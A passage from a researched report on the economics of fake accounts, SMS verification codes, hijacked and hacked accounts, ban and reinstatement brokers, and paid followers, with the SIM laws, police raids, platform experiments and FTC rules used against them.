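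One country's strict SIM rules matter less to a buyer who doesn't care where the number comes from. Someone who wants a Facebook account can use a British number for 10 cents instead of paying the Japanese price. Strict SIM rules therefore mainly protect people on services where the number's country is visible. To make fake accounts more expensive everywhere, the countries with the cheapest numbers would have to adopt such rules too.

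According to the University of Cambridge, Britain became the first country in Europe to pass a law against SIM farms, in April 2025, but the law was not yet in effect that December. The Cambridge researchers proposed using their index to measure the law's effects. They have not published such a measurement, nor has anyone else, so it is unknown whether British prices or stock have changed.

*The new threat from Russia and China is in your mobile phone* (2026), an investigation by The i Paper, found Russian and Chinese companies still offering temporary British numbers in September 2026. In November, *VodafoneThree helps police crack down on SIM farms* (Baldock, 2026) described a trial in which a British mobile operator shared intelligence with the National Crime Agency to find and disrupt SIM farms. A ban on the equipment would not directly affect a farm abroad that holds British SIM cards,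 but operators might be able to recognise and disconnect the cards.

Russia went further and made it an offence to hand a SIM card to somebody else or forward a one-time code, with fines of 30,000–50,000 roubles ($380–630), according to Meduza's *With scams flourishing in wartime Russia, lawmakers crack down*. People who take part in such a scheme for money, or to help commit another crime, face up to two years in prison, and organisers up to three. Family members may share a phone, and sharing a login is allowed if the other person uses it lawfully.

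The law took effect on 1 September 2025, and this time the stock on sale changed. Vendors suspended sales of codes for Russian numbers that month, according to the University of Cambridge. Vendors based in Russia kept selling numbers from other countries. Russian codes had been the cheapest of the five in the table, at 8 cents, but a customer who could use a British number instead would have paid 2 cents more. How many customers switched is unknown.

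CyberInsider's *Russia blocks new user registrations on Telegram and WhatsApp* reported that by the end of October, Russian mobile operators were blocking the text messages and calls that the two apps use to register new users. Any later shortage of Russian codes for those apps could therefore come from the law, the block or both. The block also affected genuine users. Telegram began testing a system in which Russian volunteers' phones send the codes, according to heise online's *Russia blocks 2-factor SMS for Telegram and WhatsApp*.

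Russian fraudsters could still get SIM cards in large numbers. *В России в 2026 году изъяли более 500 тысяч сим-карт, используемых мошенниками* (2026), from the Russian state outlet RT, reports that the authorities seized more than 500,000 in the first half of 2026. That figure covers fraud in general and doesn't show how many of the cards were receiving codes for sale.

### Operation SIMCARTEL

On 10 October 2025, police in Latvia raided a business that rented out phone numbers from more than 80 countries. They seized 1,200 SIM boxes, which are devices that each hold many SIM cards, as well as 40,000 SIM cards, five servers and the company's two websites. The Latvian State Police's *Starptautiskā operācijā “SIMcartel” Valsts policija likvidē IT infrastruktūru, kas izmantota tiešsaistes krāpšanās* estimates that customers had used the service to open about 50 million accounts on more than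 160 online services. Austria, Estonia and Finland helped with the operation. Eurojust's *Decisive action against various online scams* reports that authorities froze over €700,000.

The account total is an estimate from the investigation. CyberScoop gives Europol's figure as more than 49 million and says the full scale was still under investigation. Using each of the 40,000 cards to open one account on each of 160 services would produce 6.4 million accounts, about an eighth of the estimate. So the business must have used many more cards over the years, used its numbers several times on the same platform, or both.

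Police linked the service to about 3,200 fraud victims in Latvia and Austria, who together lost nearly €5 million. Those losses average only about 10 cents per account. Either most of the accounts had other uses or the investigators had found only a small part of the harm.

It is unknown whether the raid made codes more expensive. The Cambridge team's published data ends in July 2025, and neither of the seized websites was among the four vendors that supplied its prices. The index still collects prices every day, so later data could show whether the remaining vendors raised theirs or ran short in the weeks after 10 October. A price rise would suggest that the seized sites' customers had moved to those vendors, although a general increase in demand could have the same effect.

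Similar businesses were still operating a year later, including in the same city. Daily Baltic's *Latvian police seize 150 devices in SIM-card scheme probe* (2026) reports that officers searching addresses in Riga in late September 2026 found 150 SIM boxes with about 4,450 active cards. This network had about a ninth as many cards as the SIMCARTEL network. Police named one suspect and reported no connection between the two. The smaller network may have served some of the same customers, or may have been running all along.

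Much smaller operations can also supply organised fraud. That same month, police in Mumbai arrested three people accused of providing WhatsApp accounts to investment fraudsters abroad. According to *Mumbai Cyber Crime* (Apraj, 2026), they had 669 SIM cards and 100 handsets. A supplier of that size needs little capital, so newcomers could probably replace a closed farm fairly quickly, at least for customers who can use Indian numbers.

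### The reported closure of SMS-Activate

SMS-Activate, one of the four vendors in the Cambridge price data, reportedly closed in December 2025. The reports come from other sellers, who stand to gain its customers and disagree about the date. No police force or court is known to have announced action against it, so the closure and its cause remain unconfirmed.

If SMS-Activate did close, the index may have moved around that date even if no other vendor changed its prices. For example, if two vendors hold equal stock and charge 10 and 30 cents (invented numbers), the average is 20 cents. If the cheaper vendor disappears, the average rises to 30 cents, and if the researchers then add a reserve vendor at 10 cents, it falls back to 20. Testing whether the closure affected the market would require tracking the surviving vendors' prices and stock before and after it. It is not known where SMS-Activate's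 customers went.

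## Hijacked accounts, hired hackers and bribed insiders

Some sellers provide text-message codes for opening new accounts, while others deal in accounts that already have an owner. Bulk hijackers steal whichever accounts they can and sell them to customers who don't care whose they are. Hackers for hire target a specific account that a customer names. Related businesses charge to get people banned or to get banned accounts restored, sometimes by bribing the platform's staff.

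### Fourteen million hijacked Twitter users

Several of the researchers who had bought fake Twitter accounts went on to look for stolen ones. For *Consequences of Connectivity* (2014), Thomas, Li and colleagues collected 8.7 billion tweets with links, posted by 168 million users between January and October 2013. They grouped tweets that shared a link or had nearly the same wording, and kept only groups involving at least 2,000 users.

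Stolen accounts were hard to tell from fake ones because both may post the same advertisement. The researchers waited a month and checked what had happened to the tweets and the accounts. Owners of stolen accounts tended to notice the spam and delete it. Nobody deleted the spam from fake accounts, but Twitter often suspended those accounts. Popular jokes and news stories mostly stayed up. The team labelled about 1,700 groups by hand and trained a program to sort the rest by these signs and a few others. The program was right 99.4% of the time in tests, and it found 13.9 million hijacked accounts and 4.7 million fake ones.

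The larger figure depends on a debatable definition. About 3.7 million of the hijacked users had given account access to schemes that promised them free followers and then advertised through their accounts. Some may have joined willingly, but the researchers counted them all as hijacked because they had lost control of what their accounts posted. Without these users, the total is about 10 million. But the study also missed small campaigns and any that spread only by private message.

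The study gives no prices for stolen accounts, but it shows why a spammer might pay more for one than for a fake. The typical stolen account was 18 months old and had about 100 followers. Half of the fake accounts were less than a month old, and half had fewer than ten followers. One stolen account could therefore reach as many followers as ten or more fakes, which would have cost about 40 cents at the time.

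The followers of a stolen account are also more likely to be real people who trust its owner. Users who followed 20 hijacked accounts were ten times as likely to be hijacked themselves as users who followed one, though this may be partly because friends share bad habits. Age and a good record make advertising accounts more valuable too. According to *Ad Account Theft*, an article by the security company Mimecast, older stolen accounts sell at a premium of two to four times because platforms trust established advertisers.

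A platform can't suspend a stolen account without punishing the victim. Most hijackings in the Twitter study lasted a single day, yet 21% of victims never tweeted again, compared with 3% of a random sample. Victims had been less active even before the hijackings, so hijacking may not explain the whole difference.

Bulk hijacking also depended partly on the trade in fake accounts. In 35% of hijacking campaigns, more than 100 fake accounts helped start the spread, so removing fakes early could also have prevented some thefts. Thomas and colleagues estimated that stopping every campaign within 24 hours would have spared 70% of victims, because only 30% posted spam on a campaign's first day. The estimate assumes that the hijackers would not have started a new campaign instead. Acting that quickly was feasible, because Twitter could have used deletions of spam tweets as a warning, and half of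 the deleted tweets were gone within an hour.

### Hiring a hacker to break into one account

Bulk hijackers are of little use to someone who wants to read one particular person's email. For *Hack for Hire* (2019), Mirian, DeBlasio and colleagues posed as customers of 27 services, mostly Russian-speaking, that claimed to break into Gmail accounts. Working with Google, they invented a victim for each job, with an inbox of plausible old messages, a website, a Facebook profile and a friend or colleague. Every account had two-factor login, which required both the password and a code texted to the owner's phone.

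Ten services never replied, nine turned the job down and three were scams. One scam website showed a progress bar, then asked for money to decrypt a password it had never obtained. Only five services attacked anyone, and three of them logged in. A fourth delivered a password, took more money to get past the code, then stopped answering.

Four of the five hackers relied on phishing, tricking the account owner into giving up login details. The fifth tried malware and failed. The researchers played the victims and often entered the details the hackers wanted, so the experiment shows what a hacker can do once a victim is fooled, but not how often real people are fooled.

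Successful jobs cost between $100 and $460. The three services that logged in all had profiles vetted by forum moderators, which suggests that vetting helps buyers avoid cheats. But the researchers did not look up the profiles of the 22 services that never attacked, so some of those may have been vetted too.

The five services that attacked advertised these prices in October 2018:

| Account to break into | Advertised price |
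|---|---|
| Mail.ru | $54–77 |
| Yandex | $77–108 |
| Instagram | $231–306 |
| Facebook | $306 |
| Yahoo | $92–384 |
| Gmail | $77–385 |

One seller's price for hacking a Gmail account had tripled since early 2017, from $123 to $384. Mirian and colleagues suggested that stronger protection had made each job harder, or that a shrinking market had left fewer customers to cover the fixed costs. The seller's Yahoo price rose almost in parallel, so changes at Google can't fully explain the increase. Two other sellers did not change their prices.

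The evidence that two-factor login raises costs is more direct. Several services said they could do nothing without the victim's phone number. One asked for $690, about twice its earlier quote, after discovering the extra code, but eventually accepted $383.

The study also includes data on real victims. The three successful services logged in with identical software that hardly changed in eight months, so Google could recognise their other attempts. Google found 372 targets between March and October 2018, or about 13 a week, not counting anyone who ignored the phishing messages.

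Google's automated risk checks noticed something unusual about every one of these logins and asked for more than a password. In 68% of cases Google wanted a texted code, which the hackers eventually supplied for 34% of accounts. In another 19% it asked only for the owner's phone number, and the hackers got that right 52% of the time. If those success rates apply to the accounts that faced each check, the hackers passed on about a third of all targets:

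0.68 × 0.34 + 0.19 × 0.52 ≈ 0.33

The other 13% faced various checks whose results the researchers did not publish. Even if the hackers passed all of those checks, they failed on more than half of the accounts.

If one-third of Gmail jobs had succeeded at $384 each, the three services would have earned about $7,000 a month combined. That small sum is consistent with the researchers' suspicion that account hacking was a sideline for these sellers.

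Mirian and colleagues recommended physical security keys, small devices that confirm a login only on the genuine website and give the victim no code to type into a fake page. The researchers did not test the keys against these hackers, and they expected wide adoption to push the trade towards malware that takes over a session after the owner has logged in, which infostealers can do.

### Bans and reinstatements for sale

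Some customers want an account closed rather than broken into. Sellers file false reports that an Instagram user has broken the rules, so that Instagram's moderation system bans the account. In 2021 VICE found one seller charging €5–30, depending on the number of followers, and another charging $60. The second seller claimed to have made a five-figure sum in under a month. That would take at least 167 bans, or nearly six a day, which is possible if the work is mostly automatic.

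Getting an account back cost far more, with one victim quoted $3,500–4,000, about 60 times the price of the more expensive ban. The accounts that had attacked this victim followed the account that was offering to help. A seller who does both jobs can get accounts banned for free and still make money by restoring them.

ProPublica described such a business in 2023. A seller known as OBN took orders to get accounts banned and offered to reverse bans for as much as $5,000. In messages to Tiara Johnson, a performer with 2.8 million followers, OBN said somebody had paid $3,000 to have her banned. Johnson paid the same amount to have her account restored but never got it back. OBN claimed to have made about $300,000 from bans and reinstatements. Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, acknowledged that some of OBN's attempts to ban accounts had worked, but said OBN had mostly lied about being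 able to ban and restore accounts.

About two weeks after ProPublica asked Meta for comment, the company sent a cease-and-desist letter to a man the reporters had connected with OBN. By then OBN had announced that it would no longer offer bans and was offering usernames and verification badges instead, which is product displacement if its account is accurate.

Idriss Qibaa, who ran a similar operation called Unlocked 4 Life, turned it into something like a protection racket. Court Watch's *Meta Sues Alleged Violent Extortionist For Holding Instagram Accounts Hostage* reports that he claimed on a podcast that more than 200 people paid him every month to keep their accounts, and that he earned over $600,000 a month. That would be roughly $3,000 per customer. Meta sent Qibaa a cease-and-desist letter in February 2024 and closed his accounts, but according to its lawsuit he opened new ones.

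Criminal charges were harder to evade. Qibaa pleaded guilty in February 2025 to extortion, money laundering, stalking and sending threats. He was sentenced to three years in prison and must pay a $75,000 fine and $200,000 in restitution, according to *Las Vegas Man Sentenced To Three Years In Prison* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Nevada, 2025). The crimes all took place after Meta's letter. They were much more serious than filing false reports, so the case is little evidence of how courts would treat a seller who never threatened anybody.

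### Staff who reopen accounts for money

Sellers of reinstatements often claim to know somebody inside Meta, and some of them are lying. Kay Jenkins, a model and estate agent, paid OBN $5,000 and then paid another $8,000 to a supposed Meta employee who turned out to be OBN. ProPublica found no Meta employee who had taken OBN's money. But the customers and influencers interviewed for BuzzFeed News' *Creators Are Turning To Shady Instagram Dealers To Restore Their Suspended Accounts* thought some dealers had real access, because those dealers could restore an account instantly.

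The Wall Street Journal published better evidence in November 2022. Meta had an internal recovery system called Online Operations, or "Oops", intended for prominent users and the friends and families of staff. According to Engadget's *Meta reportedly fired staff for hijacking Facebook and Instagram accounts*, the Journal's sources said Meta had dismissed or disciplined more than two dozen workers over the previous year for taking over users' accounts. The workers included security guards at Meta's offices who worked for a contractor, Allied Universal. Some of the workers had allegedly accepted thousands of dollars in bribes.

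The same access could help a thief or an account owner with a genuine problem. TechSpot reports that a Californian model paid a middleman $7,000 to recover an account with 650,000 followers. It also reports that Meta accused a former security contractor of breaking federal computer-fraud law by helping others hijack accounts after he was fired. He said he had only helped about 20 friends and relatives.

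Bribes can be far smaller than the value of the accounts they reopen. In a separate case, Facebook fired an employee who had reportedly taken thousands of dollars to reactivate ad accounts connected to a marketing firm. The Week's *Facebook fires employee who reportedly accepted bribes to reactivate banned ad accounts* says that the firm had placed more than $50 million in ads as part of its scam.

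Many of the ordinary customers couldn't get Meta to answer. CPO Magazine reports that some locked-out users bought virtual-reality headsets for hundreds of dollars because the headset division had a customer service line. *How underground brokers use their connections inside Meta to profit* (Blaze Baum and Posadzki, 2025) describes how Bobby Monks, a dog walker, lost her Instagram account in under a minute after clicking a link that seemed to come from a friend. According to The Hustle's *Would you pay to get your Instagram account back?*, she contacted Meta dozens of times without success and then paid a broker about $1,200.

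Blaze Baum and Posadzki's investigation for The Globe and Mail showed that the trade continued after the dismissals. In the passages Longreads quotes, people familiar with the business say that brokers split the fee with their contact at Meta and charge more for accounts that have large followings or were banned over something serious, such as sexual content.

In February 2025 Meta also sued a broker, the photographer Daniel Folger, for selling reinstatements and usernames. The asking prices for usernames were $700 to $50,000, according to PetaPixel's *Meta Sues Photographer for Illegally Selling Instagram Handles for $50k* (2025). Fstoppers' *Meta Sues Photographer Over Alleged Instagram Username Scheme* adds that Meta accused Folger of getting banned accounts reopened with an employee's help. OBN had once asked a customer to pay through Folger, who denied working with OBN.

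### Why one account can cost thousands of dollars

| Service | Reported price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on a small Instagram account | €5–30 | VICE |
| Ban on an account with 2.8 million followers | $3,000 | ProPublica |
| Break-in to a Gmail account | $77–385 | Mirian and colleagues |
| Recovery of an Instagram account | $1,200–7,000 | The Hustle, TechSpot |
| Instagram username | $700–50,000 | PetaPixel |

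A new Twitter account cost four cents in 2013 because buyers would take any account and software could produce thousands. A hired hacker has to break into a specific person's account, however careful that person is. The hackers in the 2019 study sent about ten messages per job, over as long as 25 days, and usually collected nothing if they failed. If one job in three succeeds, a $384 fee brings in an average of $128 per attempt. A protection that halves the success rate therefore doubles the fee a hacker needs to break even, assuming each attempt takes the same work.

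Bans are cheap because the platform's own moderators and software handle most of the removal. The price rises with the size of the account, and so does the amount its owner stands to lose. Jenkins had been earning $15,000–20,000 a month with the help of her account. At $15,000 a month, each day offline costs $500, so paying $3,500 makes sense if it brings the account back more than a week sooner.

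A bribe also has to compensate the insider for the risk of being caught. Suppose a contractor has a 2% chance of being caught each time they do a favour, and would lose $30,000 in wages if they were. The expected loss is $600 per favour, so a smaller bribe isn't worth taking. If closer auditing raises the chance to 10%, the bribe has to exceed $3,000. In this invented example, better audits would make the bribe too expensive for the dog walker, but not for the influencer or a fraudster with millions to spend on advertising.

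### Audits and automated support

It is unclear whether Meta's controls on staff have worked. The company caught and dismissed some offenders in 2022, but the investigation published in June 2025 shows that others carried on or took their place. Court records cited in that investigation suggest that Meta did not know how many of its workers were involved. It had asked courts to make brokers name their contacts, and would have had little need to if its own logs reliably identified them. A rise in brokers' prices for the same kind of account would suggest that the audits were working, but nobody seems to have tracked those prices.

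Another approach is to give people less reason to pay brokers. In February 2023 Meta announced a subscription that included access to a human support agent. Subscribers still get priority, according to The Hustle, but in 2025 other users complained of unanswered appeals and brokers still found customers.

Meta has also been moving more of this work to software, and in March 2026 it said it would use fewer outside moderators and more AI, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Software can't take a bribe, but anyone who learns of a flaw in an automated tool can exploit it, whereas a corrupt employee handles one request at a time.

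That happened to Instagram's AI-assisted account recovery system in 2026. Meta's *Notice of security incident* (2026) says that a bug may have let outsiders reset passwords and enter accounts between 17 April and 31 May. According to Whittaker's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (2026), Meta notified at least 20,225 people that their accounts had been compromised. That is about 3,100 accounts a week, compared with the 13 a week that three hired hacking services attempted in 2018. The number of accounts the hackers sold is not known.

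Accounts with two-factor login were not vulnerable. Meta disabled the chatbot, removed the code that had let it reset accounts and began checking its other chatbots for similar faults.

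## Paid followers and likes: blocking compared with delayed removal

Sellers of followers, likes and comments need thousands of accounts to fill their orders. A platform can refuse a fake like when it arrives, or accept it and delete it later. In 2017 researchers from Facebook and the University of California, San Diego tried both on Instagram, and sellers reacted very differently to each.

### Where the followers come from

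The simplest way to sell followers is to register fake accounts, or buy them from suppliers of bulk and phone-verified accounts, and have them follow whoever pays. Businesses that do this on Facebook are known as like farms. They emerged because companies treat the number of likes on a page as a measure of its popularity, according to *Measuring, Characterizing, and Detecting Facebook Like Farms* (Ikram, Onwuzurike and colleagues, 2019).

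Sellers have to use each fake account many times. Devumi, an American seller, charged $3,997 for 500,000 Twitter followers, according to the law firm Davis+Gilbert (2019). That is 0.8 cents per follower, while a Twitter account bought in bulk cost about four cents in 2013. At those prices, a seller would have to use each account for at least five paid follows to recover its cost. Accounts that follow many unrelated customers are fairly easy to detect.

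More sophisticated sellers use their customers' own accounts. *Following Their Footsteps* (DeKoven, Pottinger and colleagues, 2018) studied five services whose customers handed over their Instagram passwords. Three of them logged in as the customer and followed or liked strangers, in the hope that some would do the same in return. When the researchers signed up more than 150 accounts of their own, strangers followed back 10–16% of the time and returned likes only 2–4% of the time. A customer who wanted 100 new followers therefore needed the software to follow roughly 600–1,000 people. Followers gained this way are real people, so they are hard to distinguish from those an account attracts without a service.

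The other two services ran networks in which customers' accounts liked and followed one another. Customers received small numbers of likes and follows free and paid for more. The larger network charged $20 a month for 250–500 likes on every new photo and $70 for 2,000–4,000. It also charged $15 to exempt an account from liking other people's photos, and about 24,000 active customers seem to have paid for this. Automated following cost between 34 cents a day and $99 a month.

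These businesses were much bigger than the sellers of fake Twitter accounts. The larger network had about a million customers over 90 days in late 2017, though only about 5% of them paid. DeKoven and colleagues multiplied the number of apparently paying accounts by list prices and estimated its revenue at about $880,000 a month or slightly more. That one month's revenue is nearly twice the highest estimate of what 27 Twitter account sellers made in a year. Including the three following services, the total was about $1.4 million a month. Between 69% and 89% of each business's revenue came from customers who had paid before, so sellers had good reason to respond when customers complained.

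### The Instagram experiment

Instagram could already recognise the services' customers, but it didn't want to ban people who also used their accounts normally, so the researchers acted only against unusually heavy activity. They set a daily limit on follows and likes for each internet network the services operated from, such as a hosting company's. If ordinary users shared the network, the limit was a level that 99% of them stayed below, but it could be much lower if only the services used the network. The researchers calculated the limits once, at the start, so that sellers couldn't raise them by being more active.

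The researchers then used a fixed rule to divide Instagram accounts into ten equal groups. For six weeks, one group had its excess follows and likes blocked, another had its excess follows removed after a day, and a third group served as a control. The experiment therefore affected at most 20% of each service's customers. The researchers could not apply delayed removal to likes. They also left out the smaller like-trading network because Instagram's existing defences already kept it under control.

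All the remaining services noticed the blocked follows immediately. They cut the number of follows per customer below the limit and then kept testing the limit. The speed suggests that software made the adjustment, and the researchers found publicly available code for one of the services that checked for blocks. None of the services reacted to delayed removal during the six weeks, although Instagram was deleting every follow above the limit.

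Blocking likes drew a slower response. Only the like-trading network reacted during this trial, and it took about three weeks, perhaps because its operators first had to write code to detect blocked likes.

The services might have overlooked removals that affected only one customer in ten, so the researchers ran a second trial on 90% of accounts and kept the other 10% as a control. They used delayed removal for about a week, and the services again did not react. When the researchers switched to blocking, the services cut their activity back to the limit, as before. Only a handful of legitimate users complained to Instagram during the two trials.

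Instagram kept the measures running for several more months, blocking likes and removing follows after a day. All the services eventually sent their likes through other internet networks, where the blocks did not apply, and one used a large collection of proxies. One business had also moved its follows to another network but later moved them back, presumably because its operators had not worked out that Instagram was still deleting follows from the original network.

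### What sellers learn from a block

Blocking lets sellers test the platform's defences quickly and for free. If a seller's software follows people until Instagram blocks it, the seller learns the limit on the first day. The seller can then try a different network or a slower pace and see at once whether the change worked. With delayed removal, the seller needs software that counts the missing follows a day later, and has to rule out other explanations for them. This check isn't difficult to write, but the seller has to think of it first.

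DeKoven and colleagues concluded that delayed removal is the better long-term strategy. An accurate detector takes work to build, and a platform gets more use out of one that sellers don't know about. The Twitter purge, by contrast, was immediately obvious to sellers.

Delayed removal may also have done little harm to the services that followed strangers on a customer's behalf, which could be another reason they did not react. Instagram notifies people immediately when somebody follows them, so a stranger could follow the customer back before Instagram deleted the original follow, and the customer would keep the new follower. The services also offered to unfollow people automatically afterwards, and unfollows made up 17–25% of their activity. The published results don't include how many new followers the customers kept.

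The like-trading network is a better test, because customers had ordered every follow that Instagram deleted there. The network did not react either, which supports the researchers' interpretation. But it earned most of its money from likes, so it may not have been watching follows closely.

After a few months of blocked likes, the like-trading network, the largest business in the study, could no longer deliver reliably. It listed all its services as "out of stock" and stopped taking payments. The paper does not say whether it reopened. Delayed removal cleaned up fake follows as long as sellers didn't notice, but it is not known to have stopped anyone from selling them. A platform that mainly wants accurate follower counts should probably prefer delayed removal, while one that wants to put sellers out of business may have to let them see that their product has stopped working.

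Delayed removal also leaves every fake follow in place for a day. That matters little for a follower count, but a fake comment or a burst of likes may have had its effect by then.

Instagram's next public campaign, which began in November 2018, was aimed at customers. Instagram told people who used such apps to change their passwords and warned that it might limit features for anyone who kept using them, according to Fortune (2018). AFP's *Instagram ousting fake followers* (2018) noted that a new password disconnects the app. But a customer who wants more followers can give the new password to another service. Instagram had shut out several automation services the year before, when a spokesperson told Fortune (2017) that "new apps are launching all the time".

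### Like-trading networks on Facebook

Facebook had already dealt with similar networks. *Measuring and Mitigating OAuth Access Token Abuse by Collusion Networks* (Farooqi, Zaffar and colleagues, 2017) describes how the networks exploited popular outside apps with weak security settings. An app that connects to Facebook receives an access token, a string that lets it act for a user without their password. Members gave their tokens to the network, which used them to like other members' posts.

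According to Weise (2017), the researchers found more than 50 websites offering free likes on these terms, with about a million accounts in total. Fortune (2017) put the number of likes at 100 million or more, about 100 per account.

The team told Facebook in May 2016 and worked with it on countermeasures. One of these, which DeKoven and colleagues describe as large-scale, was to block the internet networks that the like-trading networks' operators used. By September 2017 Facebook was telling CBS News that it had blocked the like-trading networks and no longer saw the activity, and that it was investigating other techniques that could produce fake likes "in smaller volumes". The Instagram services responded to blocking similarly, by doing less per account.

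The same kind of blocking seems to have worked better on Facebook than on Instagram, where the services switched to other networks. One possible reason is that the Facebook services depended on a small number of poorly secured apps, and tightening an app's settings affects every service that relies on it. The Instagram services had their customers' passwords and imitated the official app, so Instagram had no comparable weakness to fix. Also, Facebook itself claimed that its blocking had succeeded, just after the research had embarrassed the company.

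Even if the claim was right, like-trading did not disappear. The Instagram network with a million customers was operating in late 2017. DeKoven and colleagues did not examine whether its operators or members had come from Facebook, so they may have moved from one platform to the other, or the network may have been a separate business.

### Test purchases from 2019 to 2025

NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research centre in Riga, has bought fake engagement in six rounds since 2019 to see how much of it platforms remove. In the first round, it spent €300 on about 54,000 comments, likes, views and followers on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and YouTube, and four-fifths were still online four weeks later. Three years later, Fredheim, Bay and colleagues found that no platform had improved since 2021 and that manipulation was still cheap.

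*Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) covers the latest round, which took place between September and November 2025. The team used ten sellers and posted non-political content from accounts it had created for the purpose. It identified about 30,000 fake accounts that delivered its orders.

| Platform | Price of a fake account, 2025 | Fake accounts removed after five weeks, 2025 | Engagement left after four weeks, 2020 | 2024 | 2025 |
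|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X (Twitter) | €0.013 | 82% | 74% | 62% | 43% |
| YouTube | €0.067 | 55% | 97% | 79% | 56% |
| TikTok | €0.072 | 4% | 100% | 100% | 68% |
| VKontakte | €0.715 | 96% | not tested | 99% | 70% |
| Facebook | €0.086 | 39% | 97% | 93% | 79% |
| Instagram | €0.008 | 22% | 92% | 99% | 84% |
| Bluesky | €0.116 | 55% | not tested | not tested | 100% |

TikTok's 2025 figure is uncertain, because the report's text gives 83% instead of 68%.

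On the four platforms from the first round, the average share left online fell from 83% in 2024 to 66% in 2025. Nearly all the improvement since 2019 therefore came in one year. Platforms also removed half of the fake accounts on average, up from 13% in 2024. Some of the change may be due to the choice of sellers, since the researchers used more sellers than before and some sellers' accounts are easier to detect.

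Removing fake accounts did not always remove the engagement they produced. VKontakte, a Russian social network, removed 96% of the fake accounts but left 70% of the engagement in place, including likes from accounts that no longer existed. TikTok removed hardly any accounts but a larger share of the engagement. Buyers care mostly about the engagement, so VKontakte's account removals did less damage to the product than one would expect from the 96% figure.

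Removal raises the price of each like or follower that lasts. If 43% of an order survives for four weeks, as on X, the buyer pays 2.3 times the list price for each one that survives. On Instagram, where 84% survives, the multiple is only 1.2. Both are small compared with the tenfold rise after the Twitter purge.

The list price of a standard basket of likes, comments, views and followers rose on X, which became the most expensive platform, and rose slightly on YouTube and Instagram. On Facebook it continued a fall of several years. Some products were still extremely cheap. For example, €10 bought 156,000 views on X.

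The 2025 purchases brought in about 99,000 comments, likes, shares and views for a reported €252, or about 390 per euro, compared with 180 in 2019. The comparison is rough because the mix of products and platforms changed. The report also gives €252 as the cost of a separate advertising test, so one of the two figures may be a mistake. The experiment's ten cryptocurrency payments came to about $230, which suggests the ordinary purchases did cost roughly that much.

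Sellers delivered about 77% of the orders within three days in 2025, compared with 96% a year earlier. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues treat slow delivery as a sign that platforms are detecting more. Sellers could also be spreading out their deliveries to stay below limits, as the Instagram services did, in which case slow delivery would partly reflect successful evasion.

User reports made little difference. Five days after the researchers reported a sample of the fake accounts, no platform had removed more than a quarter of them. TikTok removed fake engagement from posts the researchers had pointed out, but left it on the others.

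For the advertising test, the researchers used ready-made advertising accounts, which sellers offered for Meta's platforms, TikTok and YouTube. They spent €130 on adverts that received about 206,000 views, then €121 on fake comments under them. On Instagram, sellers delivered more than three times the comments ordered. They delivered about a quarter of the order on X, about a fifth on YouTube, and almost none on Facebook or TikTok. Facebook and TikTok could evidently protect adverts much better than they protected ordinary posts.

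### Devumi and the law on fake influence

Devumi, which sold the half-million follower packages, took in about $15 million between 2015 and 2017, according to The Global Legal Post's *This is not 'fake' news*. It made around 250,000 sales, so the average order was about $60. The New York Times published an investigation of the company in January 2018, and New York's attorney general also investigated it. Devumi and its affiliates dissolved that August and September.

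Legal penalties came later, in 2019. On 30 January, New York and Florida announced the first US settlements to find that selling fake engagement is illegal deception, according to Proskauer's *In Groundbreaking Settlements, Attorneys General Find Fake Social Media Engagement Illegal* (2019). The Hill's *Company that sold fake social media followers settles with NY state* reports that New York's was for $50,000. In October, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, settled what it called its first complaint over the sale of fake indicators of influence. The owner agreed to a $2.5 million judgment but had to pay only $250,000, according to MediaPost's *FTC Sanctions CEO Of Company That Sold Fake Followers*.

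The New York and federal payments add up to $300,000, or 2% of Devumi's revenue over those three years. A seller could treat that as a modest business expense. Publicity and the investigation appear to have shut Devumi down before it faced any penalty, but they may work less well against sellers who are anonymous or based abroad. It is not known where Devumi's customers went.

Facebook had been suing people for longer. In April 2015 it announced that it had won $2 billion in judgments against spammers, according to MarTech's *Facebook Shows Its Fake-Like Fighting Teeth*. That total doesn't show how much Facebook collected. Inquirer's *Facebook strips smiles from fake 'like' sellers* (2015) reported that Facebook also said many sellers of fake likes were closing. About a year later, Farooqi and colleagues told the company about the like-trading networks.

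In August 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission unanimously approved a rule on fake reviews and followers, which took effect on 21 October, according to Everything-PR's *FTC Fake Review Rule* (2026). Most of it concerns product reviews, but one section forbids both selling and buying fake indicators of influence, such as followers or views from bots. Each violation can cost up to $53,088.

CustomsMobile's *Misuse of fake indicators of social media influence* (2024) reproduces two limits on the rule: the seller or buyer must have known, or should have known, that the indicators were fake, and the misrepresentation must serve a commercial purpose. The rule therefore covers a shop that buys followers to impress customers, but probably not a teenager who buys likes to impress classmates.

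The large maximum penalty may not change much for sellers. If a court had counted each of Devumi's sales as a violation, the limit would have been about $13 billion, yet the FTC accepted $250,000 from its owner. The rule may affect buyers more, since an established business has assets and a reputation to lose.

Known enforcement has been about reviews and testimonials, with no known case under the new section against a seller or buyer of followers. By December 2025 the FTC had alleged a violation in one case, over testimonials for a business that made false earnings claims, according to DLA Piper (2025). That month it sent warning letters to ten companies. The examples in the letters included paying employees to get five-star reviews from friends and family, according to KJK's *FTC Consumer Review Rule Enforcement* (2026). In 2026 the government brought further cases under the rule against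 a home-services company and a seller of height supplements, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule*.

### Did the market shrink?

There is little sign that it did. Sellers still filled most orders within three days in 2025, and a euro bought at least as much engagement as in 2019. X removed fake accounts at a high rate, but sellers could replace each one for just over a euro cent, about a third of what a fake Twitter account had cost in 2013. Court seizures of sellers' websites have not made paid engagement hard to find either.

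But prices and availability don't show how much people are buying, and the only recent sales figures come from cryptocurrency payments. Latvia's Financial Intelligence Unit traced four of the ten payments in the 2025 experiment to the sellers' addresses. Those addresses had received about $433,000 since 2023, of which $265,000 went to a seller apparently based in Russia. That seller was busiest in 2024, a year with many elections, and received much less afterwards.

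This is far below the $1.4 million a month that DeKoven and colleagues estimated for Instagram in 2017, but the two figures measure different things. The investigators saw only one payment address for each seller, and a seller can use many addresses and accept other forms of payment. The Instagram estimate was possible because the platform let researchers count the activity of every customer they could identify. A platform could repeat that count today to find out whether the trade has grown or shrunk, but none is known to have published one.

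## Court seizures, payment bans and arrests aimed at sellers

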